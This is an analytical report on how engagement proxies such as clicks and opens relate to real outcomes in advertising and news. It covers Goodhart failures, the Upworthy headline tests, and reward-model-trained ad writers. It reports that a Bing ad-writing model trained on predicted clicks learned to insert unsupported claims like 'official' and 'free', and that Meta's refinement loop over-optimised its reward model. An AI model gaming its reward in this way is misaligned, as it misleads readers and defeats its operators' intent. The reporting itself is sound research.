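*Regressional* failure affects every imperfect proxy. A sender who selects slogans by clicks selects for influence but also for anything else that attracts clicks, such as an appeal to curiosity, so the winner's influence is less impressive than its click rate. The selection formula with a positive ρ describes this case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this kind of failure as the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it.

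*Extremal* failure occurs when the search reaches variants unlike those in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed. Among headlines that journalists write, the ones with more clicks may also be more informative. But the highest-scoring of a thousand machine-written headlines may get its clicks by withholding the fact that readers want. Reward models are especially vulnerable to this failure, as Meta found when it trained its advert-writing model for too long.

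*Causal* failure happens when the sender changes the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. A shop may notice that customers who open more of its notifications also buy more, because keen customers do both. If it writes a misleading notification, more people will open it, but nobody will become keener on the shop. This failure can occur with the first variant the sender tries.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own interest in the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In advertising, an agency that earns a fee for each click might buy fake clicks generated by automated programs. A bandit algorithm would make this worse by moving more of the budget to wherever the fake clicks were.

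The four kinds of failure need different remedies. Shrinking the estimates corrects for regressional failure. A penalty for drifting from ordinary text, such as the one in Meta's training objective, limits extremal failure. Detecting causal failure requires an experiment that measures the real outcome, and detecting adversarial failure requires an audit of where the clicks came from.

### The surrogate paradox

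In medical research, a "surrogate" is a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome such as death. Irregular heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, and a drug was approved because it reduced them. Follow-up trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but a treatment that improves the surrogate makes the outcome worse.

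The same thing can happen with messages. Suppose a charity emails 10,000 loyal donors and 10,000 wavering ones, and tries a more alarming subject line. Among loyal donors, the open rate rises from 40% to 50%, but 30% donate either way. The new line puts off some wavering donors, so their open rate falls from 20% to 18% and their donation rate from 5% to 4%. Total opens rise from 6,000 to 6,800, while donations fall from 3,500 to 3,400. Both before and after the change, the group that opens more emails also gives more, so opens look like a very good proxy. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes a similar case for a streaming service, where a change makes loyal subscribers watch more and pushes others towards cancelling.

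*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting the danger. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by some route other than the surrogate. A countdown timer, for example, could increase clicks while making people trust the shop less. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome might be correlated only because of a common cause, such as keenness. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in one group of people when the surrogate matters for the outcome in another, as with the charity's donors.

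Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two correlations. The first measures whether people who click also buy more, while the second measures whether variants that gain more clicks also gain more purchases. Only the second is the ρ in the selection formula. Any shop can calculate the first from its ordinary records, but it reveals little about the second. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the same point about medicine, where a measurement can predict which patients will survive without predicting which treatments will help them survive. Even a good correlation across variants can hide exceptions. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes checking each group of users separately, because a proxy that works overall can favour the worse variant in some groups.

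### Clicking on impulse

Engagement may also be a poor guide to what is good for the person who clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. The paper deliberately assumes a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do.

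In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as videos in a feed. An impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2" share control. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user carries on without deciding to. The researchers call this "moreishness".

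A session has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). The user gains v − W per item in the wanted part and loses W per item in the unwanted part. So, on average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this and stays off the platform if the net benefit would be negative. More moreish content lengthens the session but lowers the benefit. The results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5 are as follows.

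| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to maximise viewing will settle on 0.8, where the user gains nothing from the visit. Session lengths alone do not show how much the user gains. If the platform keeps moreishness at zero and raises q to 0.75, the user views four items and gains 8. With q at 0.5 and moreishness at two-thirds, the user also views four items but gains only 2.

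Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen when a series of instructional videos is longer than it needs to be. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to ideal. The researchers suggest that platforms ask users how happy they were with a session and check whether people are happier with longer ones.

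The model is purely theoretical, and it treats people's considered preferences as their real ones, which those who value spontaneity might dispute. It also describes feeds, whereas an advert usually needs only one click, but impulse matters for adverts too. A countdown timer may prompt a purchase that the buyer would have declined after a minute's thought, and the seller will count that purchase as a success.

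### When an imperfect proxy beats guessing

Practitioners can reasonably reply to these worries that the usual alternative to an imperfect proxy is a hunch. By the selection formula, choosing by any proxy that correlates positively with the true outcome beats picking at random. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the variant that scores highest on the proxy out of fifty has an expected gain of 0.22 standard deviations in the true outcome.

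A measured proxy can predict the true outcome better than the measured outcome does. Suppose that slogans have true click rates around 3.2% and true purchase rates around 0.064%, that both vary between slogans by about 3% of those figures, and that the correlation r between the two true rates is 0.5. With 100,000 showings per slogan, the formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.43 between measured clicks and true purchase rates. For measured purchases the correlation is only 0.23, because purchases are so rare. Measured purchases become the better predictor only above about 530,000 showings per slogan. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore recommend sensitive proxies for small tests and well-aligned ones for large tests.

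Industry experience gives the reply some support. Experts at a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that a short-run gain rarely turns into a long-run loss. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But this evidence mostly concerns the same metric at two different times, so it does not establish that clicks track something else, such as a change of opinion.

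One of the exceptions the experts named is relevant to persuasive messages. Facebook once stopped using several quality signals, including the one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others on most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The reply therefore holds if the correlation across variants is positive, the search stays among variants like those used to establish it, and the expected gain is worth the cost of testing. Click data alone cannot confirm the first condition, so a sender also has to measure influence for many variants, as a few studies have done. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from zero takes nearly 200 variants, even if the sender knows the influence of each one accurately. At 6.4 million showings per variant, that would be more than a billion in total.

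## What tests on live platforms have found

Companies have run far more experiments on wording than academics have, usually on much larger audiences. Most of the results stay private. The published tests measure changes in clicks or opens very precisely, but few track what people do afterwards.

### Upworthy's headlines

The largest public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to bring wider audiences to videos and stories about social issues. One early success was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which drew 17 million views with the new caption "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", according to *When curiosity gaps backfire*.

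*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) is a published collection of every test Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. It contains 32,487 experiments on 150,817 "packages", each made up of a headline, a picture and sometimes a short text. Upworthy showed the packages 538 million times, and readers clicked 8.2 million times. The archive has no data on sales or on individual readers.

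For each story, editors picked a handful of packages from a longer list of drafts, and the website showed each visitor one of them at random. The editors set no sample size in advance, but watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. The dashboard also displayed a figure called "significance", but this compared a package with those in earlier tests, using a formula that the engineers kept changing. After the test, the editors chose one package for the whole site, usually the one with the best score.

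*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) includes an example of one of these tests. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings. Another headline for the same article, which called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, more than twice the rate. If the two headlines were equally likely to be clicked, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

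Few of the tests had such clear results. The average package had about 3,570 showings and 54 clicks, enough to reliably detect a difference only if one headline is over 50% better than another. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) examined 1,695 of the larger tests and found that only 190 had a winner clearly ahead of every alternative. Many of the headlines Upworthy chose were probably no better than the ones it rejected.

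A technical fault also affected some tests in the archive between June 2013 and January 2014. The system that stored copies of busy pages seems to have served one package at a time, so different packages reached people at different hours. Matias and colleagues marked the affected tests so that researchers can leave them out.

Pooling thousands of headline tests can reveal a pattern even when each test is too small to show which headline works better. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, pooled 12,448 tests with 205 million showings to test whether negative words attract clicks. They developed their method on a separate part of the archive and got access to the rest only after a journal had accepted their plan, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each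 negative word (such as "wrong" or "awful") raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word (such as "love" or "beautiful") lowered it by 1.0%.

These effects are small. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word adds about one click per 3,100 showings. The negative words may not explain all of the increase, because Upworthy randomised whole headlines. An editor who wrote a gloomier headline may also have made it more specific or more mysterious, and the analysis adjusts for only a few other features, such as length and reading difficulty. Robertson and colleagues do not claim that clicking made readers feel worse.

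As the researchers had predicted, words associated with sadness raised clicks and words associated with joy lowered them. Fear words unexpectedly lowered clicks, and anger words had no clear effect. Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people share with an audience in mind but click in private. If so, a system that optimises shares will learn to write different headlines from one that optimises clicks, even for the same readers.

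Click rates also fell over the period, perhaps because readers tired of the style as other publishers copied it. But the comparison is between different stories at different times, so changes in the site's audience or layout could also explain the fall. In March 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised to other publishers, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Facebook announced in 2016 that it had made headlines in this style less visible. A reward model trained on the headlines that won in 2013 would have kept scoring this style highly.

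### Predicting the winner

Ye and colleagues used 17,681 of Upworthy's headline tests to see whether a language model could pick the winner without a live test. They counted how often each method chose the headline with the highest click rate.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 30% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 38% |
| GPT-4, shown two examples first | 40% |
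| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on past tests | 47% |
| GPT-4o, trained on past tests | 49% |

People did no better than guessing when the researchers showed them pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates. Ye and colleagues conclude that models cannot replace experiments. But the scores understate the models' ability, because in tests this small the headline with the most clicks is often not the best one, and even a perfect judge of headlines would be marked wrong on many of them.

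Maiorano avoided much of this problem by using only the tests with a clear winner. On 188 of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the winner 55% of the time and GPT-4.1 62%, with no special training. Asking the models to answer as ten imagined readers of different backgrounds lowered these figures to 39% and 42%. The archive is public, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. But both models were well behind the best models of 2026, which might do better.

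A prediction that is right half the time can still be a useful starting point for a live test. Ye and colleagues built a bandit algorithm, LOLA, that treats the model's predicted click rate as if it came from earlier showings. A prediction of 3%, for example, counts as 30 clicks from 1,000 imaginary showings. For each headline, LOLA calculates two optimistic estimates of the click rate:

U₁ = c/n + α√(log t / n)

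U₂ = (c + mr)/(n + m) + α√(log t / (n + m))

Here c is the number of real clicks on the headline, n is the number of times it has really been shown, and t is the number of showings of all headlines so far. r is the predicted click rate, and m is the number of imaginary showings. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty, like the one in Yahoo's LinUCB, and α sets its size. LOLA takes the lower of the two estimates for each headline, then shows the headline with the highest value.

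Taking the lower estimate limits the damage from a bad prediction. Suppose the model predicted a 3% click rate for a headline that has drawn only 2 clicks in 200 showings, and all the headlines together have been shown 600 times. With the settings Ye and colleagues chose (m = 1,000 and α = 0.08), U₂ is 3.3%, because the imaginary clicks still outweigh the real ones. LOLA instead uses U₁, which is 2.4%, so the headline loses its undeserved lead much sooner than it would under U₂.

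The researchers compared LOLA with three alternatives in a simulation based on Upworthy's data. One was an A/B test that split the first fifth of the audience equally and then showed the rest the winner. The table shows the percentage by which LOLA got more clicks than each alternative.

| Showings per headline | A/B test | Bandit with no predictions | Model's favourite, with no testing |
|---|---|---|---|
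| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With a small audience, nearly all the benefit comes from the model's prediction, but the share from real clicks grows with the audience. This suits news, since a story may be stale before an ordinary test has finished. No actual readers took part in the simulation, which treated each headline's recorded click rate as its true one. Chance typically moves a recorded rate by about 0.19 percentage points when the average is 1.35%, so the simulation exaggerates the differences between headlines, and probably also the value of testing over relying on the model's prediction alone. Ye and colleagues add that they cannot translate clicks into revenue, and that a publisher worried about clickbait could have LOLA maximise reading time instead.

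### Training the writer on clicks

Upworthy's staff wrote their own headlines, but a program can also be trained to write messages that get clicks, and it may learn tactics that no honest advertiser would use. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained at Microsoft to write search adverts for Bing. The researchers rewarded it for a high predicted click rate and for resembling human adverts. In trials without users, 84% of its adverts broke the team's rules against unsupported claims, and almost every advert contained words such as "official" or "free".

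The team then added a penalty for using such phrases without support. This cut violations to 0.5% of adverts, but it also removed about two-thirds of the predicted gain in clicks over a model that only imitated advertisers. Microsoft tested only the version with the penalty on users, and it raised clicks by 1.3% and revenue by 1.7% compared with an earlier system.

Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger trial of Meta's AdLlama, which also learned to write adverts from a reward model trained on clicks. The trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. When an advertiser types in a text, Meta's tool suggests other versions, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Each advert can have up to five texts. Meta randomly gave about half of the advertisers AdLlama and the rest a model built on the same version of Llama 2 but trained only to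 imitate selected adverts.

After adjusting for differences between the advertisers, such as their past click rates, the click-through rate was about 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama, a relative rise of 6.7%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the rise from below 1% to about 13%. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a rise of 13%. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

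Advertisers with AdLlama made no more adverts than those without it, but they created 18.5% more variants (19.9 on average against 16.8). Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variants could also explain the extra clicks, because Meta's delivery system favours the texts that perform best, and an advert with more texts is more likely to include a good one. The experiment measured the effect of giving advertisers a different tool, so it cannot separate the effect of better wording from that of more attempts.

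It also does not show how clicks would change if every advertiser used AdLlama. Adverts from the two groups competed for the same Facebook users' attention, so some of the clicks AdLlama gained might otherwise have gone to other adverts. An experiment that randomised users or whole regions, rather than advertisers, could test this.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual goal is conversions, but say they used clicks because conversions are rare and therefore noisy. This is a good reason to train a model on clicks, but a weaker one for leaving conversions out of the results. Pooling ten weeks of adverts from almost 35,000 advertisers should have reduced the noise, though a "conversion" might be a purchase for one advertiser and an app installation for another. Without conversion figures, the paper's claim of a "substantial improvement" in advertisers' return on investment is an assumption.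 A rise in the click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3% brings 20 more clicks per 10,000 showings. If those clicks come from people who are only curious, the advertiser sells nothing more, and is worse off if it pays by the click.

### Fifty emails

Meta's next published system left the writer as it was and used past results to guide it. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a process that begins with a text written by a person:

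1. An ordinary language model writes five alternatives.
2. A reward model, trained by Bradley–Terry scoring on the advertiser's past experiments, ranks them.
3. The language model reads the ranking, writes a critique of what separates the best from the worst, and produces five more.
4. The reward model ranks all ten, and the best one goes to a human reviewer.

Meta runs this process many times in parallel and tests the approved texts on real people with Thompson sampling. In the main test, staff wrote 10 versions of a promotional email and the system generated 40. The emails went to 5.1 million people in three batches. Two smaller tests used the same method.

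| Message | Human variants | AI variants | Recipients | Best AI variant compared with best human variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 10 | 40 | 5.1 million | +45.1% |
| App notification | 3 | 10 | 2.7 million | +46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 7 | 25 | 2.1 million | +36.2% |

The main test measured open rates. Luck explains very little of the 45.1%, even though the best of many measured results usually overstates the true one somewhat (the winner's curse). If the batches were equal in size, each variant in the first batch went to about 34,000 people, enough to put the measured rates within a few per cent of the true ones.

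The comparison also favours the machine because it had four times as many attempts. The six best emails were all AI variants, but this would happen about 24% of the time even if human and AI variants were equally good on the whole. Only 22 of the 50 variants beat the average human one, so the system produced a few excellent emails among many ordinary ones. This is still an advantage for a company, which needs only one winner and can generate extra attempts for almost nothing, but it isn't good evidence that the model writes better emails than people do.

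The reward model ranked the finished emails poorly. The email it ranked first came 43rd out of 50, and the actual winner was 19th in its ranking. None of its top ten beat the best human email. Lee and colleagues argue that the model should instead be judged on whether a longer shortlist contains good candidates, and note that its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human one. However, 30 emails picked at random would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time.

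The reward model may still have made its main contribution before the test, when it helped to shape and select the AI variants. The live tests cannot confirm this because they included no AI variants written without its guidance.

Lee and colleagues examined that stage separately, without users. They trained two reward models on different sets of past experiments, used one to guide the writing, and scored the results with the other. The table shows the average gain over the language model's first attempts.

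| Scored by | One round of refinement | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding model | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| Held-out model | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

After one round, both models scored the new texts higher than the originals. The second round raised the guiding model's score slightly but lowered the held-out model's score by more than a third, which is over-optimisation. The held-out model still scored the refined texts above the originals, but the implied chance of a refined text beating an original fell from about 59% after one round to 54% after three. Meta therefore used only one round in the live tests.

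The held-out score is a prediction, so this experiment did not measure how real clicks would have changed. Both models learned from the same kind of engagement data and may make the same errors. If both overrate exaggerated promises, for example, the error would not show up in either score.

In a simulation based on the main test, with 100,000 recipients and a shortlist that included 30 AI variants, splitting recipients equally among the emails and using Thompson sampling both reliably found an email better than the best human one. Thompson sampling's main advantage was that it lost only about a third as many opens to weak variants during the search.

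Lee and colleagues did not report conversions either, because these are noisier for each variant and take longer to arrive. An open is a step further from a purchase than a click is, since the recipient has yet to read the email or follow a link. If one recipient in a thousand eventually buys something, a test with 34,000 recipients per variant could reliably detect only a difference in purchases of about 70% or more. But if Meta then sent the best human email and the best AI email to 2.5 million people each, it could detect a difference of about 8% with no more recipients than in the original test.

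### Beyond the click

Some platforms report outcomes beyond the first reaction. At Kuaishou, PushGen raised the click rate by 14% on the notifications it replaced, and by 4.0% across the whole pool of human and machine notifications for public videos. The number of daily users rose by only 0.067%. A small rise is expected because most of these users open the app anyway, and Bie and colleagues found a rise nearly three times as large among less active users.

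PushGen also has a safeguard against notifications that attract clicks and then disappoint. The model that writes the notifications was trained only on past examples where fewer than 40% of viewers quickly left the video, more than half watched for a long time, and fewer than 1% gave it a dislike. But the reward model that chooses between notifications scores them only on clicks, so a misleading one could still be chosen if the writing model produced it.

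*Interactor* (2026) describes a system that writes descriptions for search adverts. In a live test with more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million showings, it raised advertising revenue by 0.74%, and human judges gave their top grade to more of its texts. Advertising revenue is what advertisers pay the platform, so it can rise because people click more, whether or not the advertisers sell more. The 1.7% gain at Bing has the same limitation.

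Training can also use outcomes later than clicks. *RELATE* (2026) describes an advert-writing model whose reward combines conversion rate with the quality and diversity of the text. This reward is closer to the advertiser's goal, but it still does not isolate the incremental effect, which is the difference between showing a message and showing none. The live tests at Upworthy, Bing, Meta and Kuaishou do not isolate it either, because they all compared one message with another.

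Changes of opinion are even harder to measure this way. Upworthy's Yoko Ono headline brought more readers to an article about fracking, but surveying each headline's readers afterwards would not show which headline changed more minds, because the two may have attracted people who already held different views on fracking. A fair comparison would have to survey everyone shown either headline, including the roughly 99% who did not click.

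Even a considerable effect on readers would be very hard to detect by comparing the people shown each headline. The better headline raised the click rate by 0.68 percentage points. If the article changed the mind of one reader in ten, and the headlines had no effect on anyone else, support for a ban on fracking would differ by only 0.07 points between the two groups. With opinion split about evenly, detecting that difference would take a survey of more than eight million people per headline.

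## Studies that measured both engagement and influence

A few researchers have recorded both quick reactions and later outcomes for the same adverts. Some checked whether the people who click are the ones who later buy. Others checked whether the messages that get the most engagement are also the most persuasive.

### Do clickers buy?

Advertisers use clicks to choose audiences as well as messages. *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, a 2012 working paper by Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, tested how well clicks work for choosing audiences. The researchers used 58 banner campaigns run in 2011 for well-known brands, including airlines, banks and shoe companies. In each campaign, an advertising firm showed adverts to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months, leaving out any that had already clicked, bought or visited the brand's website. The researchers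 recorded which browsers then clicked, which visited selected pages of the brand's site, and which bought something within seven days. Purchases were so rare that almost half of the campaigns had fewer than one per million showings.

For each campaign, the researchers trained three models on the same facts about each browser, such as its operating system and which of 100 popular websites it had visited. They trained one model to predict clicks, one to predict site visits and one to predict purchases. They then tested how well each model predicted purchases among browsers left out of the training. If clickers resemble buyers, a model that predicts clicks well should also predict purchases well.

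The table shows the share of buyers who were in the fifth of browsers that each model ranked highest, averaged across campaigns. A random fifth would contain 20% of buyers.

| Model trained on | Buyers found, relative to chance | Share of all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.91 | 18% |
| Purchases | 1.21 | 24% |
| Site visits | 1.61 | 32% |

The click model was no better than guessing, ranking a buyer above a non-buyer 49% of the time on average. Site visits predicted purchases better than past purchases did. A model with only a handful of buyers to learn from learns traits peculiar to them, whereas site visits are common enough to reveal a pattern. In the four campaigns with hundreds of purchases, the advantage of site visits seemed to disappear.

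Dalessandro and colleagues suggest several reasons why clicks did so badly. A small number of people make a large share of all clicks, some clicks are fraudulent, and years of optimising for clicks may have produced flashy adverts that attract people with no interest in the product. The researchers also report that in 42 of the campaigns no clicker bought anything, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because purchases are rare. Suppose a million browsers see an advert, 1,000 click and ten buy. Even if clickers were ten times as likely to buy as the average browser, the expected number of purchases among them would be 0.1.

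All four authors worked with m6d, a company that sold advert targeting, and the results come from banner adverts in 2011. A more basic weakness is that the models predict who will buy, not who will buy because of the advert. The researchers argue that site visits should help identify the second group too, because they should predict purchases equally well among people who see no advert. But an advert's effect on someone is the difference between their probability of buying with the advert and without it, and a model that ranks people well on each probability can still rank them badly on the difference. A loyal customer with a 5% chance of buying, whether or not they see the advert, would come near the top of both rankings, but showing them the advert would gain the advertiser nothing.

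One clear advantage of site visits over clicks is that an experiment can count how many extra visits an advert causes, because people can also visit the website without seeing the advert.

The study also compares people rather than messages, so its results are a strong reason not to choose an audience by clicks but a much weaker reason not to choose a slogan by clicks.

### Three follows from 118 clicks

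Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tested whether adverts could persuade people who follow sources of health misinformation to follow a reliable source as well, and compared two types of message. In February 2025 they bought adverts on X, formerly Twitter, aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread false health stories. Two adverts promoted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, and two promoted Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. In each pair, one advert had a neutral message and the other urged people to "break the bubble and explore something new".

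| Account | Message | Showings | Clicks | CTR | New follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | Neutral | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% | Unknown |
| CDC | Persuasive | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% | Unknown |
| Those Nerdy Girls | Neutral | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% | 2 |
| Those Nerdy Girls | Persuasive | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% | 1 |

The persuasive CDC advert drew clearly more clicks than each of the others (p < 0.001 for each comparison). An automated system optimising for clicks would have chosen it and written more like it. But X had stopped giving researchers affordable access to follower lists, and the CDC declined to share its own, so the study could not measure whether the advert brought the agency any followers.

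Those Nerdy Girls did share their list. Their two adverts drew 118 clicks but only three follows, although each click opened a page with a follow button. Each follow cost about $164 in advertising. With numbers this small, the true follow rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7% of clicks, but even at 7%, a click would be a very poor sign of a follow.

The study cannot show whether the advert with more clicks also gets more follows, because the only two adverts with follow data had 59 clicks each. By the usual sample-size rule, distinguishing a follow rate of 0.02% from one of 0.04% would take about 120,000 showings of each advert, or roughly $4,000 per advert at the prices the researchers paid. They conclude that adverts like these are not a cost-effective way to change whom people follow, and the results for Those Nerdy Girls support this conclusion.

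In a follow-up survey of 400 X users who were sceptical of vaccines or science, many expressed mistrust of the CDC, and some were openly hostile. Some clicks on the winning advert may therefore have come from people who were curious about the agency or angry with it, but did not intend to follow it.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Counting sales instead of clicks can still mislead, because an advert does not necessarily cause the sales that follow it. The invented figures below show how much the number of sales after an advert can differ from the number it caused when a shop advertises to two groups of 100,000 people.

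| Audience | Buy after seeing the advert | Would have bought anyway | Incremental purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searching for the shop by name | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| People who have never used the shop | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

A system that maximises purchases will spend its budget on people who search for the shop by name, because their conversion rate is ten times that of newcomers. But adverts shown to newcomers cause five times as many extra sales.

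*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments on the adverts that the online marketplace eBay bought alongside search results. Adverts that appeared when people searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "ebay shoes" is already looking for eBay and, without an advert, can click on the ordinary search result. For other search terms, the adverts influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers whose purchases did not change. Overall, the returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

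Comparing people who saw an advert with people who didn't reliably measures its effect only if chance decided who saw it. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, show why the comparison is difficult, though the president of comScore, an advertising-data company, called it "straightforward" in 2008. They use typical figures from 19 experiments with retailers at Yahoo. Over two weeks, a retailer's customers spend an average of $7 each. The standard deviation is $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. A campaign that costs 14 cents per person and raises sales by 5%, or 35 cents, is a success because, at a profit margin of 50%, it earns back 17.5 cents, a return of 25%.

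If the campaign reached keener shoppers, who would have spent $8.50 without it, comparing them with everyone else would put the advert's effect at $1.85 per person, more than five times the real effect. The $1.50 gap between the groups' spending without the advert would be very hard to notice because it is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in spending.

Random assignment removes this bias but needs very large groups. With two million people, half of whom see the advert, an experiment has about a 95% chance of detecting the 35-cent effect at a lenient threshold. With 200,000 people, it misses the effect about three times in four. Clicks are easier to measure, but Lewis and colleagues point out that click counts can understate an advert's effect, since some people see a banner and later buy the product in a shop without ever clicking.

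People who would have bought anyway distort the results less in an A/B test between two messages, because each group contains about the same number of them. This no longer holds if the two messages reach different kinds of people.

### Popular videos and persuasive ones

Tucker (2011), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, tested whether the most shared adverts are also the most persuasive. The study covered 396 video adverts from 2010 for consumer goods such as clothing, electronics and fast food. A media-measurement company supplied each advert's online view and comment counts. Tucker recruited 24,367 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with about 60 people for each advert. Half watched the advert, half watched one for an unrelated product, and all said how likely they were to buy the product in the advert being tested.

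On average, watching an advert raised the share of people who said they were likely to buy the product by 6.6 percentage points. The effect was about 10% smaller for every additional million views the advert had received. If views and persuasiveness were unrelated, a pattern this strong would appear about 3% of the time. The relationship remained when Tucker left out people who had already seen or heard of the advert, so familiarity with popular adverts doesn't fully explain it.

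The measured correlation between views (on a logarithmic scale) and persuasiveness is weak, at roughly −0.1. However, with only 60 people per advert, chance adds an error of about 13 points to each advert's result, twice the size of the average effect. With this much noise, the true relationship could be considerably stronger, and only the overall pattern is informative.

More comments, unlike more views, went with greater persuasiveness. This comparison was between adverts with the same number of views, and the result was only just statistically significant. Tucker's explanation is that outrageous or provocative adverts attract views without making anyone want the product. Adverts that participants rated as outrageous or provocative had more views but fewer comments per view. Funny and visually appealing adverts had more of both, and the views Tucker could attribute to those qualities went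 with greater persuasiveness.

These are correlations across existing adverts. Nobody varied outrageousness alone, so another difference between the adverts may be responsible. Participants also had to watch to the end, which removes an advantage outrageous adverts might have in ordinary life, where people can stop watching. And participants only stated an intention to buy, which is easier than buying.

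Views are a poor guide to how well an advert persuades each viewer, but they directly measure its reach, which also matters to an advertiser who wants to persuade as many people as possible. An advert with two million views has more influence in total than one with a million, even if it is 20% less persuasive. Tucker roughly estimated that total persuasion kept rising until an advert reached three or four million views, and only 6% of the adverts got that far.

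Swayable's *Putting Metrics to the Test* reached a more sweeping conclusion about political videos, reporting that the scattered dots on its graphs "prove there's no correlation at all" between engagement and persuasion. The company and Harmony Labs, a group of media strategists, used Facebook to promote 18 videos on progressive causes, from immigration to tax reform, and recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Separately, they surveyed 10,000 people after showing each of them either one of the videos or an unrelated public service announcement. They measured how far each video changed opinions by comparing agreement between the groups.

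Eighteen videos are too few to prove that. Even if the correlation in the data were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.47 to 0.47, so engagement could be either a useful or a harmful proxy for persuasion. By the selection formula, a sender who picked the most engaging of ten videos would gain 0.72 standard deviations of persuasion if the true correlation were 0.47, almost half the gain from picking the most persuasive video. The sender would lose the same amount if the true correlation were −0.47.

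Sampling error in the survey widens this range further. If the 10,000 people were split evenly among the 18 videos and one control group, and opinion was about evenly divided, the sampling error in each video's result would be about 2.2 percentage points. If the videos' true effects also varied by about two points, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear in the data as 0.34, and reliably detecting it would take about 65 videos. A set of 18 videos would be far too small to detect the weak negative relationship that Tucker found across 396 adverts.

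This result supports replacing engagement metrics with survey experiments, which Swayable sells, and the company's account gives no correlation coefficients. Its method is still sound for measuring persuasion, because it randomly assigned who saw each video and its survey included people who did not click. However, the test used too few videos to estimate precisely how well engagement predicts persuasion.

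### When the platform picks the audience

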